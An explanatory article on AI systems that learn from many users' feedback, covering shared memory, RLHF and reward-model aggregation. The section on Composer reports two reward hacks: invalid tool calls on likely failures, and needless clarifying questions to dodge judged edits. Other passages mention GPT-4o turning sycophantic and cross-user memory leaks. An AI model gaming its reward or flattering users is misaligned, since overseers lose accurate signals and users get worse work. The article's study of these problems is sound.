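# AI systems that learn from many users: how contributions are combined and whether one user can dominate

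## How does a system that learns from many users differ from one that only answers questions?

A large language model is a program that takes text, called the prompt, and produces more text, called the response. The response depends on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that set how strongly one unit in a network affects another. Training adjusts these numbers. A company normally stops adjusting them when it puts a chatbot into service, so all users get responses from the same fixed weights. If the model also keeps no memory between conversations, it is stateless, and nothing a user does in one conversation carries over to another.

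Some operators also collect users' ratings, corrections, accepted edits and follow-up messages, and use them to update one model or one memory that serves everybody. This is pooled learning, and whatever one user adds to the pool is that user's contribution. What one user types can therefore change what other users later receive.

### One correction in four systems

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot for a driving route, and it suggests one that crosses a bridge. She replies that the bridge has closed. Where her correction ends up depends on how the operator built the system.

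| System | Where the correction is | How long it lasts | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stateless model | In the text of the conversation | Until the conversation ends | Her, in that conversation |
| Private memory for each user | In a store tied to her account | Until she or the operator deletes or replaces it | Her, in later conversations |
| Fixed weights, memory shared by all users | In a store that serves every user | Until someone, or an automatic clean-up, removes or rewrites the entry | Anyone whose question retrieves the entry |
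| Weights retrained on pooled feedback | Spread through the weights | Until later training overwrites it | Everyone who uses the new version |

The stateless model keeps routing her around the bridge for as long as she stays in the same conversation, because each new response takes the whole conversation so far as its prompt. When she starts a new conversation the next morning, the model routes her over the bridge again. Praise has no lasting effect either. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article from the AI news site Transformer, points out that telling a chatbot it did a good job leaves its weights unchanged.

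A private memory is a set of notes for each account, which the software looks up and adds to the prompt without changing the model's weights. ChatGPT, for example, has drawn on all of a user's past conversations since 10 April 2025, as well as on the items the user asked it to keep, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. A correction can be stored in more than one place, so deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days, according to its help article *Memory in ChatGPT*. According to the same article, if the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on in a personal account, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information to train its models, so the same sentence can be in both a private memory and a training set. By default, OpenAI does not train on data from business and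 education workspaces.

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes and tests Spark, a good example of a memory that all users share. Spark serves agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating software. After each task, the agent receives feedback and writes a short rule of the form "when this happens, do that". In our example, the rule would be something like "when a route crosses this bridge, use the tunnel". The rule goes into a store that every connected agent can search, whoever the user is and whichever model the agent runs on.

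Tablan and colleagues ran 97 simulated bank-customer tasks, four times each. Their comparison agent could search about 700 policy documents but kept nothing between attempts. With Mistral Large, an agent using Spark that was told only whether each attempt had worked succeeded 1.6 times as often as the comparison agent. When it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure, it succeeded 2.6 times as often and solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the comparison agent never solved. With Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, corrections raised the success rate from about 25% to about 40%. There are reasons to discount these results somewhat. The three researchers work for the company that makes Spark. The benchmark's own checker supplied the feedback, so it was always right, whereas users such as drivers reporting road closures would sometimes be wrong. The tasks were also repeated,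 so much of the gain comes from reusing answers the agent had already received.

Retraining works differently, because it stores no entry such as "the bridge has closed" to look up. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the usual practice, in which developers gather feedback, train a new version, test it and release it to everyone. The woman's correction, along with everyone else's, slightly adjusts a great many numbers in the model. The new version may then suggest the right detour, give more cautious answers about bridges in general, or show no detectable change.

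### How a judgement becomes a change in the weights

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow questions. Next they collect people's preferences between responses and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to score any response by how much people are likely to prefer it. Finally they have the language model generate many responses, score them with the reward model, and adjust its weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

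The raw material is usually the pairwise comparison, a judgement that response A to some prompt is better than response B. To turn comparisons into scores, developers assume a formula that goes back to Bradley and Terry in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here $r$ is the score, and equal scores predict an even split. If "the bridge is closed, take the tunnel" scores 2 points above "take the bridge", the formula predicts that people will prefer it about 88% of the time. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make people's judgements most probable. The formula has no term for who made each judgement, which matters when people disagree.

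A reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and if training pursues its scores without restraint the results go bad. Lambert calls this over-optimisation. So developers add a penalty for moving far from the starting model. The quantity they maximise is the average reward minus $\tau$ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities over responses have moved from the old ones. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the same purpose for the penalty, to stop the model deviating too much from its reference point. The best possible solution has a simple form, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) states:

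$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\tau}$$

The trained model's probability for each response is proportional to the starting model's probability times a factor that grows with the reward. Suppose there are only two possible responses, the starting model gives "closed" a 10% chance and "open" 90%, and "closed" scores 2 points higher. With $\tau = 1$, the chance of "closed" rises to 45%. A larger penalty, $\tau = 2$, raises it to only 23%, and a smaller one, $\tau = 0.5$, raises it to 86%. The feedback is the same in all three cases, but it moves the model by a different amount depending on the $\tau$ the developer picks. A response to which the starting model gives almost no chance will stay rare unless its reward is very large, so this kind of training is an awkward way to teach a new fact such as a road closure. Lambert says it mainly affects style and subtle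 preferences that are hard to quantify.

Some developers train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, introduced in 2023, works this way. The term "preference tuning" covers methods with and without a reward model.

### What pooling changes

The most obvious difference is that what one user contributes can change the answers other users get, for better or worse. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*. They built a memory that shares procedures between users but keeps each user's preferences separate. For the driver, "check for closures before choosing a route" is a procedure, and her dislike of tunnels is a preference. On website tasks, across four models, agents that could use other users' procedures got 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points more steps right than agents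 with only their own user's history. Sharing helped most where the user had little relevant experience. When agents could also consult other users' preferences, labelled as hints with no authority, all four models scored 1 to 8 points lower on a coding benchmark than with shared procedures alone.

Even a helpful remark can do damage if the system drops the conditions under which it was true. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions about hospital records. One user asks for a count of last year's patients and adds that by "last year" she means the past 12 months. The agent answers correctly and stores the exchange. A later user asks for last year's patients, meaning the calendar year, and gets a count for the past 12 months with no sign of the error. The same thing could happen with the bridge correction if the bridge had closed only to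 lorries.

Yang and colleagues wrote a set of such harmless conventions, stored each one, and then ran related tasks for other users with GPT-4o. Between 57% and 71% of those later runs changed, depending on the dataset. These rates don't estimate how often this happens in offices, because the researchers designed the conventions to be able to cause errors, paired them with related tasks, and kept only tasks that the agent got right without them. They do show that when a convention could cause an error, the agent usually applied one user's convention to another user's task. Rewriting entries before storage to remove anything local cut the rate from 57% to 6% in a simulated Slack workspace, but only from 71% to 33% on one of the hospital datasets, where the stored records include program code. None of these tests involved deliberate planting of bad behaviour, known as poisoning, which is a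 further problem.

Once a system keeps changing, its answer to a question also depends on when someone asks it. This helps the driver, since the bridge really did close, but it is a problem for anyone who has to certify the system. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative piece describes an imaginary coding assistant that updates its weights whenever users accept or reject its suggestions. Safety testers examine it in January and find that it refuses to write malware. Over the following months users push back on refusals, most of them for legitimate reasons, and training on what satisfies users gradually makes the assistant more willing to comply. By summer the January test report no longer describes the model in use. The scenario is not backed by measurements, but its reasoning assumes only that user satisfaction drives the updates. If nobody updates a model between releases, the January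 report stays valid until the next version.

The system's outputs also help determine the data it learns from next, which creates a feedback loop. Dong, Ye and colleagues at Microsoft Research deliberately built such a loop in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026). They had a model play two simple text-based puzzle games, extracted general lessons from the transcripts, and trained the model to act as though those lessons were in its prompt when they were not. The updated model then played again to generate the next round of transcripts. Success rates rose from round to round, and in one game the average response had shrunk to about 70% of its original length by the third round.

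These experiments used small models in tiny worlds, and the puzzle's feedback that a move hit a wall was accurate whatever the model had done before. People's reports are less independent of the system's earlier responses. If every response now sends drivers around the bridge, few will go near it, and hardly anyone will be able to report that it has reopened. This could get worse as more people use the system, though none of the experiments tests that.

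A system that learns from many users can also leak one user's information to another. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes MemLeak, a study by Mudgal and colleagues in which a search over the pooled memory of synthetic users returned entries belonging to a different user. Any one of three measures blocked the leak: splitting the store by user, filtering entries by owner before the search, or checking ownership of the results. The first measure means going back to private memories. Model weights carry no ownership labels, so none of the three has an obvious counterpart once a user's details have been used in training.

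Mistakes also become harder to trace and to undo. The Oxford piece points out that a stored document can be deleted if it causes trouble, whereas nobody has a reliable way to remove a problem from the weights. It is also hard to tell whether a harmful response came from the original training, the later learning or some interaction of the two. The piece is right about weights, but it slightly understates how hard it can be to remove something from a shared memory. When a contribution repeats an existing rule, Spark adds it to that rule as supporting evidence. Spark also generates new rules by generalising over clusters of old ones, so some of its rules have no single contributor. In the memory that Hu and colleagues built, removing an item from one user's collection does not necessarily remove the matching item from the shared one. If our driver learned that the bridge was open after all and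 deleted her own note, the system could still send everyone else on the detour.

### Stateless models also come from many people

Even a stateless model gets its weights from text that huge numbers of people wrote and from the judgements of people the developer hired to compare responses. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, call the use of people's data in training sets a passive and involuntary form of participation. They also describe a more active form, in which OpenAI took responses that ChatGPT users had flagged as untrue, added further labelled comparisons, and used both to train reward models that made GPT-4 less prone to invent facts than GPT-3.5.

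A chatbot without memory can be stateless on any given afternoon even though the product learns from its users over a couple of years, through successive releases. The two kinds of system differ in whether their current users keep changing them. A model that someone downloads and runs on a laptop, without sending feedback anywhere, stays stateless no matter how many people's writing it was trained on.

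### Why continual learning was still called unsolved

Continual learning, in its strict sense, means updating a model's weights as new experience arrives, without retraining from scratch or losing what the model already learned. At the start of 2026, the common view was that nobody could do this at scale. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material overwrites the old. Researchers first saw it in small networks more than 35 years ago, and according to Transformer, there is some evidence that it is worse in larger language models. A model could also lose its safety training, which is stored in the same weights as everything else. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought the problem would take more than a few years to solve, while Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted a satisfying solution within 2026.

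Research has advanced since then, and Dong and colleagues report that their method harms a model's performance on unrelated tasks less than a rival method of training in the same lessons. But in June 2026, Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* still complained that the leading labs discard what their models encounter in use when they could be training on it, though the essay also gives the opposing argument that if a model can hold six months of work in its prompt, its weights may never need to change. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, also describes language models as mostly static once deployed. It introduces a test of whether a system can go beyond repeating a new fact, by dropping an outdated belief or combining the fact with older knowledge. Researchers don't fully agree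 on what the problem is. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, object that the field treats continual learning as a matter of managing context and preventing forgetting, when the aim should be a model that grows more competent as the world changes.

Douglas's prediction could still come true by December, but pooled learning does not depend on it. A shared memory needs no change to the weights. A company that retrains in batches can mix old data with new to limit forgetting, and test each version before anyone uses it.

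## How does what users do become a change in the shared model?

Few people who use a chatbot or a coding tool stop to grade its responses, so an operator who wants to train on their behaviour has to decide which of their actions count as a judgement on one.

Explicit signals are those people give on purpose. A thumbs up or down shows whether someone approved of a response, but not why or what a better answer would be. A side-by-side choice between two responses is a pairwise comparison, so it can be used directly in the reward-model formula. However, the preferred response may still be bad, and asking people to choose interrupts them.

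Implicit signals come from what people do anyway. If a programmer accepts an edit and it is still in her file later, it was probably usable, though she may have missed a bug. Someone who repeats a question probably didn't get what she wanted the first time, but the repetition doesn't show what was missing. An annoyed follow-up often shows that, if software can interpret it, but people who give up and leave don't send one.

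Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 109 real conversations and marked every user message that reacted to the previous response. Later in the conversations, more than half of the messages did, and praise was rare. When asked to find these messages, GPT-4o-mini caught only 36% of them, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback. Some users praised the model for complying with requests it should have refused, so a system that rewards whatever users praise would also reinforce that compliance.

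### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor makes an AI code editor. The first model it trained on live user behaviour was Tab, which suggests edits as a programmer types. Cursor rewarded Tab when users accepted a suggestion and penalised it when they didn't. The sizes of the reward and the penalty determine how likely acceptance must be before Tab should show a suggestion. If, for example, an accepted suggestion earns 3 points, a rejected one loses 1, and showing nothing earns 0, then a suggestion with probability $p$ of acceptance earns $3p - (1-p)$ on average. This is above zero only if $p$ is above 25%.

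In March 2026 the company described a similar loop for Composer, its model for larger coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, give the steps:

1. Cursor serves the current version of the model, known as a checkpoint, to users.
2. The editor records how they respond, until Cursor has billions of tokens of interactions. A token is a word or part of a word.
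3. Software converts those responses into rewards.
4. Training adjusts all the model's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
5. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to check for serious regressions.
6. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the new checkpoint and starts again.

One round takes about five hours, so users can get several new versions in a day. The speed keeps the training data "on-policy", meaning that people were reacting to the same model that is being trained, or nearly the same one. Training on older data would partly correct behaviour the model no longer shows, and Jackson and colleagues say it would also be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. The batches have to be large because individual reactions are noisy. For example, a programmer might delete a good edit because her plans changed.

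Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users. Edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and the time users wait (latency) fell by 10.3%. Cursor reported these figures itself, without sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures are also close to what the training rewards, so we would expect some improvement in them whether or not the code got better.

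Cursor has since released Composer 2.5, which did better than GPT-5.5 at lower reasoning settings in a comparison of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Pulse 2.0's *Cursor* reports that Composer 2.5 was trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In one kind of task, the model has to rebuild a feature deleted from a working program, and automatic tests check the result. The increase in synthetic tasks makes it hard to tell how much of the later improvement came from users.

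### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

Reward hacking means getting a good score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Jackson and colleagues describe two ways Composer did this.

Cursor's model, Composer, often has to call tools, for instance to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally threw away any example in which the call was invalid. Training therefore penalized failed attempts with valid calls but not invalid calls, so Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

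In the other hack, Composer began putting off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so it could avoid losing points on a risky edit by asking a question instead, which left no code to judge. Some questions are worth asking, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking more of them, and without a correction the rate of editing would have dropped sharply. Cursor's engineers spotted the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

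Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real people use the product. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to finish and will object. They say that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. That is true, but the reward may well not capture what users want. The model that asked needless questions avoided penalties but did less of the work users had asked for. People can also reward behaviour that is bad for them, as happened in 2025 when an update to GPT-4o that drew on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings made it flatter its users.

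### Training on the code people keep

While Cursor turns a kept edit into a score, Tencent uses the kept code itself as the right answer. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes the process for a code-completion model, which fills in code at the programmer's cursor. The software records the text just before and after the cursor and tracks what is between them as she accepts, rewrites or deletes the suggestion. Once she moves to another file or changes the surrounding text, the software takes whatever is now in the gap as the answer the model should have given. A second language model trims this to the piece she needed at that moment, and further checks remove faulty code, passwords and malicious patterns. The completion model then trains on what is left.

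The product had more than 10,000 daily users at Tencent Cloud, who each made about 273 requests a day, but the main training set held only 50,000 examples. Over five months, the share of suggestions that users accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The share of all code that came from the model also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%, so the higher acceptance rate is unlikely to be due entirely to the model offering safer suggestions. These are again the company's figures, and its engineers kept improving the whole process during those months, so the increases don't measure the effect of the feedback alone.

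The Tencent researchers acknowledge that code someone leaves in place may still be a quick workaround. They also give less weight to edits that the model rates as very improbable, to keep out things like large pasted blocks. This presumably also reduces the influence of people who code in unusual ways.

### Learning from the user's next message

In ordinary conversation, the user's next message is often all there is to learn from, because there is no finished work. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns from this message without ratings or a reward model. Models can often fix a response once a user has complained about it, and the method relies on this ability.

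In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model responds "YES, water is wet", and the user complains. The method then adds the complaint to the original prompt and has the same model recalculate how likely each token of its original response would have been. It doesn't write a new response. "YES" is still a good start, but the words after it are now much less likely. The score for each token is

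$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where $x$ is the conversation up to that point, $y_i$ is the token, $y_{<i}$ is the part of the response before it, and $o$ is the user's next message. If the complaint lowers a token's probability from 60% to 10%, the score is about −1.8 and training makes that token less likely. A rise from 50% to 90% gives about +0.6. The aim is a model that responds as if it had seen the complaint in advance. If the user simply changes the subject, the probabilities hardly move and the model learns almost nothing.

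Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several small models on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, which contains the roughly 3% of WildChat conversations where users' messages show signs of feedback. WildChat is a collection of real conversations with GPT models. The researchers also trained a copy of one model, Qwen3-8B, on a random sample of WildChat of the same size.

| Test | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
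|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general quality of responses) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard (maths and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest, but notable because the conversations were unlabelled. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved much more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but lost 1.2 points on maths and coding. Training it to imitate the responses in the conversations lowered its AlpacaEval score to 18.9, so the gains did not come from copying GPT.

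Under idealised assumptions, each update increases the satisfaction of whoever sent the message. In a test with a single simulated user, the updated Qwen3-4B beat the original more than 85% of the time by that user's standards after only 50 interactions. In another test, the user's preferences flipped after 250 interactions, and the model soon reversed what it had learned. Adapting this quickly can be useful in a personal assistant but is riskier in a shared model. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method cannot by itself distinguish well-meant feedback from attempted manipulation.

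*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines a similar method with ordinary scoring. A separate judge model reads each response and whatever came next, and votes several times on whether the response was good, bad or neither. The majority vote becomes the reward. If the next message contains a usable correction, the judge also condenses it into a short hint, and training moves the model towards what it would have written with the hint in its prompt. For example, "thanks, looks good" produces only a reward, while "you should have checked the file first" also produces a hint. Judging and training run separately from the service, so users don't have to wait for them.

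In a simulation with users from different professions, the model adapted to each user's preferences in about 10.3 sessions. The server labels every session so that it can match each reaction to the right response. Even with these labels, one person's reactions can change the weights everyone else uses if users share a model.

Liu and colleagues got less encouraging results in 2025. They had GPT-4o-mini use users' complaints to rewrite the responses in those conversations, then trained two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the rewrites. For comparison, they trained the same models on responses that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the original questions alone. Using the complaints improved scores in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, but lowered them in all four on WildBench, which has longer and more complicated requests. In the worst case, Mistral-7B scored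 31.8 with the complaints and 51.7 without them. One possible explanation is that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, while a model trained on complaints learns to infer unstated wishes.

The two sets of results don't directly contradict each other, because they come from different models, benchmarks and training methods. Liu and colleagues trained on complete new responses, while the 2026 method only rescores the old ones. The results also agree to some extent that the benefit is less reliable on harder tasks, since performance on maths and coding fell slightly in the 2026 experiments when the conversations were random or the model was smaller.

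### How widely should a correction apply?

A user's complaint can be reasonable without justifying a change to the model for everyone. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to separate complaints that justify such a change from those that don't. Suppose the driver replies, "The bridge is closed, I hate tunnels, and will it rain tomorrow?" The system first splits this into three comments. The first is a "Fix" because any correct route has to avoid the closed bridge. Her dislike of tunnels is a "Spec" because some correct routes avoid tunnels and others don't. The question about rain is "Null" because it has nothing to do with the quality of the route. The model sorts the comments itself, using a fixed set of rules.

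A version of Kleine Buening and colleagues' method uses Fix comments to train an add-on to the weights that changes the default response. Spec comments train a second add-on, which takes the request and the default response and either keeps the response or refines it. Null comments have no effect. When Qwen3-8B sorted comments from real conversations, 19% were Fix, 43% were Spec and 38% were Null.

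On MemoryBench, a benchmark with simulated users, the full system raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, while training on whole messages with the earlier method raised it only to 49.6. Li and colleagues also built both Fix and Spec comments into the default of Ministral3, a 14-billion-parameter model. It scored 51.1, compared with 51.4 when they discarded the Spec comments and 53.2 with the full system. So building people's conditional preferences into the default was no better than ignoring them.

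Training on real conversations raised Ministral3's win rate over the original responses by only about one percentage point. Feedback from real people is harder to use than feedback from simulated users. Li and colleagues found fully usable feedback in 97.0% of the simulated tasks but only 50.4% of the real ones. This gap is a reason to discount any result that depends on simulated users, including the one for OpenClaw-RL.

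This sorting is also limited in a shared model because the second add-on receives the request and the response, but nothing that identifies the user. It could learn that certain kinds of routes should avoid tunnels, and then give another driver a longer route.

### Shared memory retrieves entries and does not average them

A shared memory doesn't change the model's weights, so the driver's correction stays a separate entry. In Spark, built by Tablan and colleagues, each entry contains a title, the lesson, and a question that a future agent might ask, such as "which crossing is open?" When an agent searches the store, Spark ranks the entries by relevance and estimated reliability, which depends on agents' reports of whether an entry helped. The agent then reads the results as part of its prompt. Spark also filters out malicious and low-value contributions before they enter the store, prunes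 old entries and tries to reconcile conflicting ones.

Suppose 999 drivers indicate that a bridge is open and one says it has closed. With preference tuning, the single report would barely affect the model. A shared memory might contain both claims, and the answer would depend on which of them the search returned. An entry can decide the response when an agent retrieves it, and has no effect otherwise. A shared memory can therefore preserve rare but correct knowledge that would be lost in an average, but one wrong entry can also do a lot of damage on its narrow subject.

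Memory entries can help agents that did not write them. Tablan and colleagues gave Mistral Large a frozen copy of the memory that Claude Sonnet 5 had built up from corrections. Mistral's success rate was 28.9%, compared with 6.4% without memory and 17.0% when it learned from its own corrections. Mistral's memory also raised Claude's success rate from 24.8% to 31.4%, even though Claude was the much stronger model. There was little sign that irrelevant entries interfered. Of the 13 tasks that Mistral had solved at least once without memory, it still solved 10 or 11 with memory, depending on the kind of feedback. A loss that small could be due to chance.

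### What happens when the learning continues

Most research on learning from feedback measures one or a few rounds of training. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) ran 127 trials, some lasting a simulated year. In each, a very small model worked by day and trained at night on the attempts a judge had accepted. Most trials used a simulated online shop and scored the model from 0 to 100.

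When the judge had the true outcome, the score rose from about 13 to 62 within a week. In the only year-long trial of this kind, it stayed between 55 and 64 after the second week. When the model judged its own work with access to the user's comments, scores in the year-long trials peaked at around 52 on day 6, fell back to their starting level by day 14, and averaged 5 at the end of the year. In shorter trials, three alternative designs for the part of the model that learns did not prevent the decline.

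Kongsilp then trained a separate model to judge attempts from the user's reaction. This judge gave the top score to an attempt in which the agent bought nothing, because the simulated shopper thanked it warmly for trying before leaving. Scores in three of five trials fell to nearly zero after the agent learned from one to three such failures on the first night. With a stricter judge, which first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, four of five trials stayed at 53 to 60 for two weeks. Their scores then fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although few of their lessons were wrong. The strict judge accepted only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for the judge that knew the outcome, but Kongsilp doesn't know whether having so few lessons caused the decline.

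The worst results came from a customer-service test in which customers could not see whether the agent had changed their booking. Their thanks were sincere and the judge read them correctly, but 80% of the accepted lessons were failures. The share of test tasks solved by the larger of the two models, with 1.7 billion parameters, fell from 23% to 4%. It still fell to 13% when the true outcome was used instead of the judge's reading. Most of the model's correct lessons then came from airline tasks, and it got worse at the other kinds.

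These models were tiny and had few lessons to learn from. In the shop trials, the judges that went by users' reactions accepted at most six attempts on the first night, so a single misread "thank you" could make up much of a night's training. It would hardly matter in a batch of billions of tokens. But if most users thank an assistant for failures they cannot see, a larger pool will contain more of the same error. Programmers can at least run the code, and the acceptance rate at Tencent rose steadily for five months, though engineers adjusted the process throughout.

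## What does averaging over users produce?

Retraining one model on many people's behaviour combines their contributions into a single change to its weights. Any procedure that does this is an aggregation rule, even if the developers used a standard training formula and never thought of it as one. An operator can average the changes that different people's data would make to the model, or pool everyone's preferences in one dataset and fit one reward model to them.

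### Averaging model updates

Federated averaging, which researchers at Google introduced in 2016, trains a shared model on data that stays on users' phones. In each round, a server sends out the current weights. Each phone trains its own copy for a while on its owner's data and sends back the new weights, and the server combines them:

$$w_{\text{new}} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the set of weights from phone $k$, $n_k$ is the number of training examples on that phone, and $n$ is the total across all phones. People with more data have more influence on the average. Suppose three phones hold 100, 300 and 600 examples, and training moves one weight by +0.20, −0.10 and +0.05 respectively. The shared weight then moves by 0.1 × 0.20 − 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.05, which is +0.02.

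Weighting by data makes the average match training on pooled data, at least in the simplest case. If each phone takes only one training step on all its examples before reporting back, the weighted average is exactly the step a central computer would take on everyone's data together. If the phones take more steps between rounds, the models on phones with very different data diverge, and the match is only approximate.

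Federated averaging therefore keeps the raw data private, but it doesn't settle disagreements between users in a new way. If the phones are fitting a reward model to their owners' comparisons, the result is roughly the model that pooling those comparisons in one dataset would have produced. The outcome of disagreements therefore depends on how fitting one reward model to everyone's comparisons combines them.

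### Why pooling works when people agree

With $\sigma(t)$ as shorthand for $1/(1+e^{-t})$, the Bradley-Terry probability that people prefer response $y$ to response $z$ is $\sigma(r(y) - r(z))$. Training looks for the scores that minimise this loss, summed over all the comparisons collected:

$$L(r) = -\sum \log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

A comparison adds 0.13 to the loss if the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Training therefore mostly corrects comparisons in which the rejected response currently scores much higher.

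Suppose route A is one point better than route B for every driver, but the drivers judge in a hurry. The formula predicts that each driver picks A 73% of the time, so a system that learned from one comparison would have a 27% chance of learning the wrong ranking. If 25 drivers each make one comparison, the chance that most of them pick B is only about 0.7%, because their errors largely cancel. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, note that if everyone shares the same values, enough noisy comparisons would recover those values, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

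This is the main argument for pooling, and it is a good one for questions such as whether code runs or a bridge is open. Pooling does not help with errors that everyone makes in the same direction, such as thanking an assistant for changing a booking when it never did.

It also depends on people wanting the same thing. Because the formula ignores who made each comparison, the fitted scores are the same whether every driver picks A 60% of the time, or 60 drivers in 100 always pick A and 40 never do. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys what happens in the second case, using social choice theory, the mathematics of combining individual preferences into a group decision. According to the survey, standard reward modelling treats the people who make the comparisons as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. When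 the conflicts are real, fitting a reward model amounts to holding an election in which the loss function determines the voting rule.

### The voting rule inside the reward model

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that reward models fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss rank responses by their Borda score, which is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers a response to a randomly chosen alternative. This rule is a version of one named after Jean-Charles de Borda, an 18th-century French mathematician. According to Halpern and colleagues, the key equation goes back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

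The derivation is short. Let $p(y,z)$ be the share of people who prefer $y$ to $z$, and let $q(z)$ be the chance of drawing response $z$ for a comparison. With unlimited data, the average loss is

$$L(r) = -\sum_{y,z} q(y)\,q(z)\,p(y,z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)$$

At the minimum, nudging any single score makes no difference to the loss, so the derivative with respect to $r(y)$ is zero:

$$q(y)\sum_{z} q(z)\,\Big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) - p(y,z)\Big] = 0$$

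Dividing by $q(y)$ and moving one term across gives

$$\sum_{z} q(z)\,p(y,z) = \sum_{z} q(z)\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)$$

The left side is the Borda score of $y$, which is how often it actually wins. The right side is how often the fitted scores predict it will win. The right side depends on $y$ only through $r(y)$ and increases with it, so a response with a higher Borda score must also have a higher reward.

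Nothing in this argument requires people to behave as the Bradley-Terry formula says. It does require several other things:

- The number of comparisons is unlimited.
- The reward model is flexible enough to give each response its own score, whatever scores it gives to the others.
- Both responses in a comparison come independently from the same pool, and the person judging them is a random member of the population whichever pair comes up.
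- The loss has a minimum at finite scores. If one response wins every comparison, its best score is infinite. Siththaranjan and colleagues avoid this by adding a small penalty on large scores, which leaves the ranking intact.

Real reward models don't meet the flexibility condition, because one network has to score every response to every prompt. Halpern and colleagues describe what can happen when a reward model computes a score as a weighted sum of fixed features. In some populations, everyone prefers one response to another, yet the fitted reward ranks them the other way round. The same weights are fitted to all the comparisons at once, so a unanimous preference can be overridden if few comparisons depend on the same features. This can't happen with a fully flexible reward. The Borda result therefore describes the rule that training approximates, and a real model may be worse.

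### One hundred drivers

Suppose 100 drivers can choose between three routes: a tunnel (A), a ring road (B) and a ferry (C). Sixty of them rank the tunnel first, the ring road second and the ferry last. The other 40 dislike tunnels and rank the ring road first, the ferry second and the tunnel last. Each figure below is the share of drivers who prefer the route on the left to the one at the top.

| | Tunnel (A) | Ring road (B) | Ferry (C) | Borda score |
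|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel (A) | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| Ring road (B) | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| Ferry (C) | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

The tunnel beats each rival by 60 to 40, but the ring road has the highest Borda score and so gets the highest reward. If we set the ferry's score at 0, the fitted scores are about 1.24 for the tunnel and 1.55 for the ring road. The reward model therefore predicts that 58% of drivers prefer the ring road to the tunnel, but only 40% do. No set of scores fits all three comparisons, and the ring road's unanimous win over the ferry pulls its score up.

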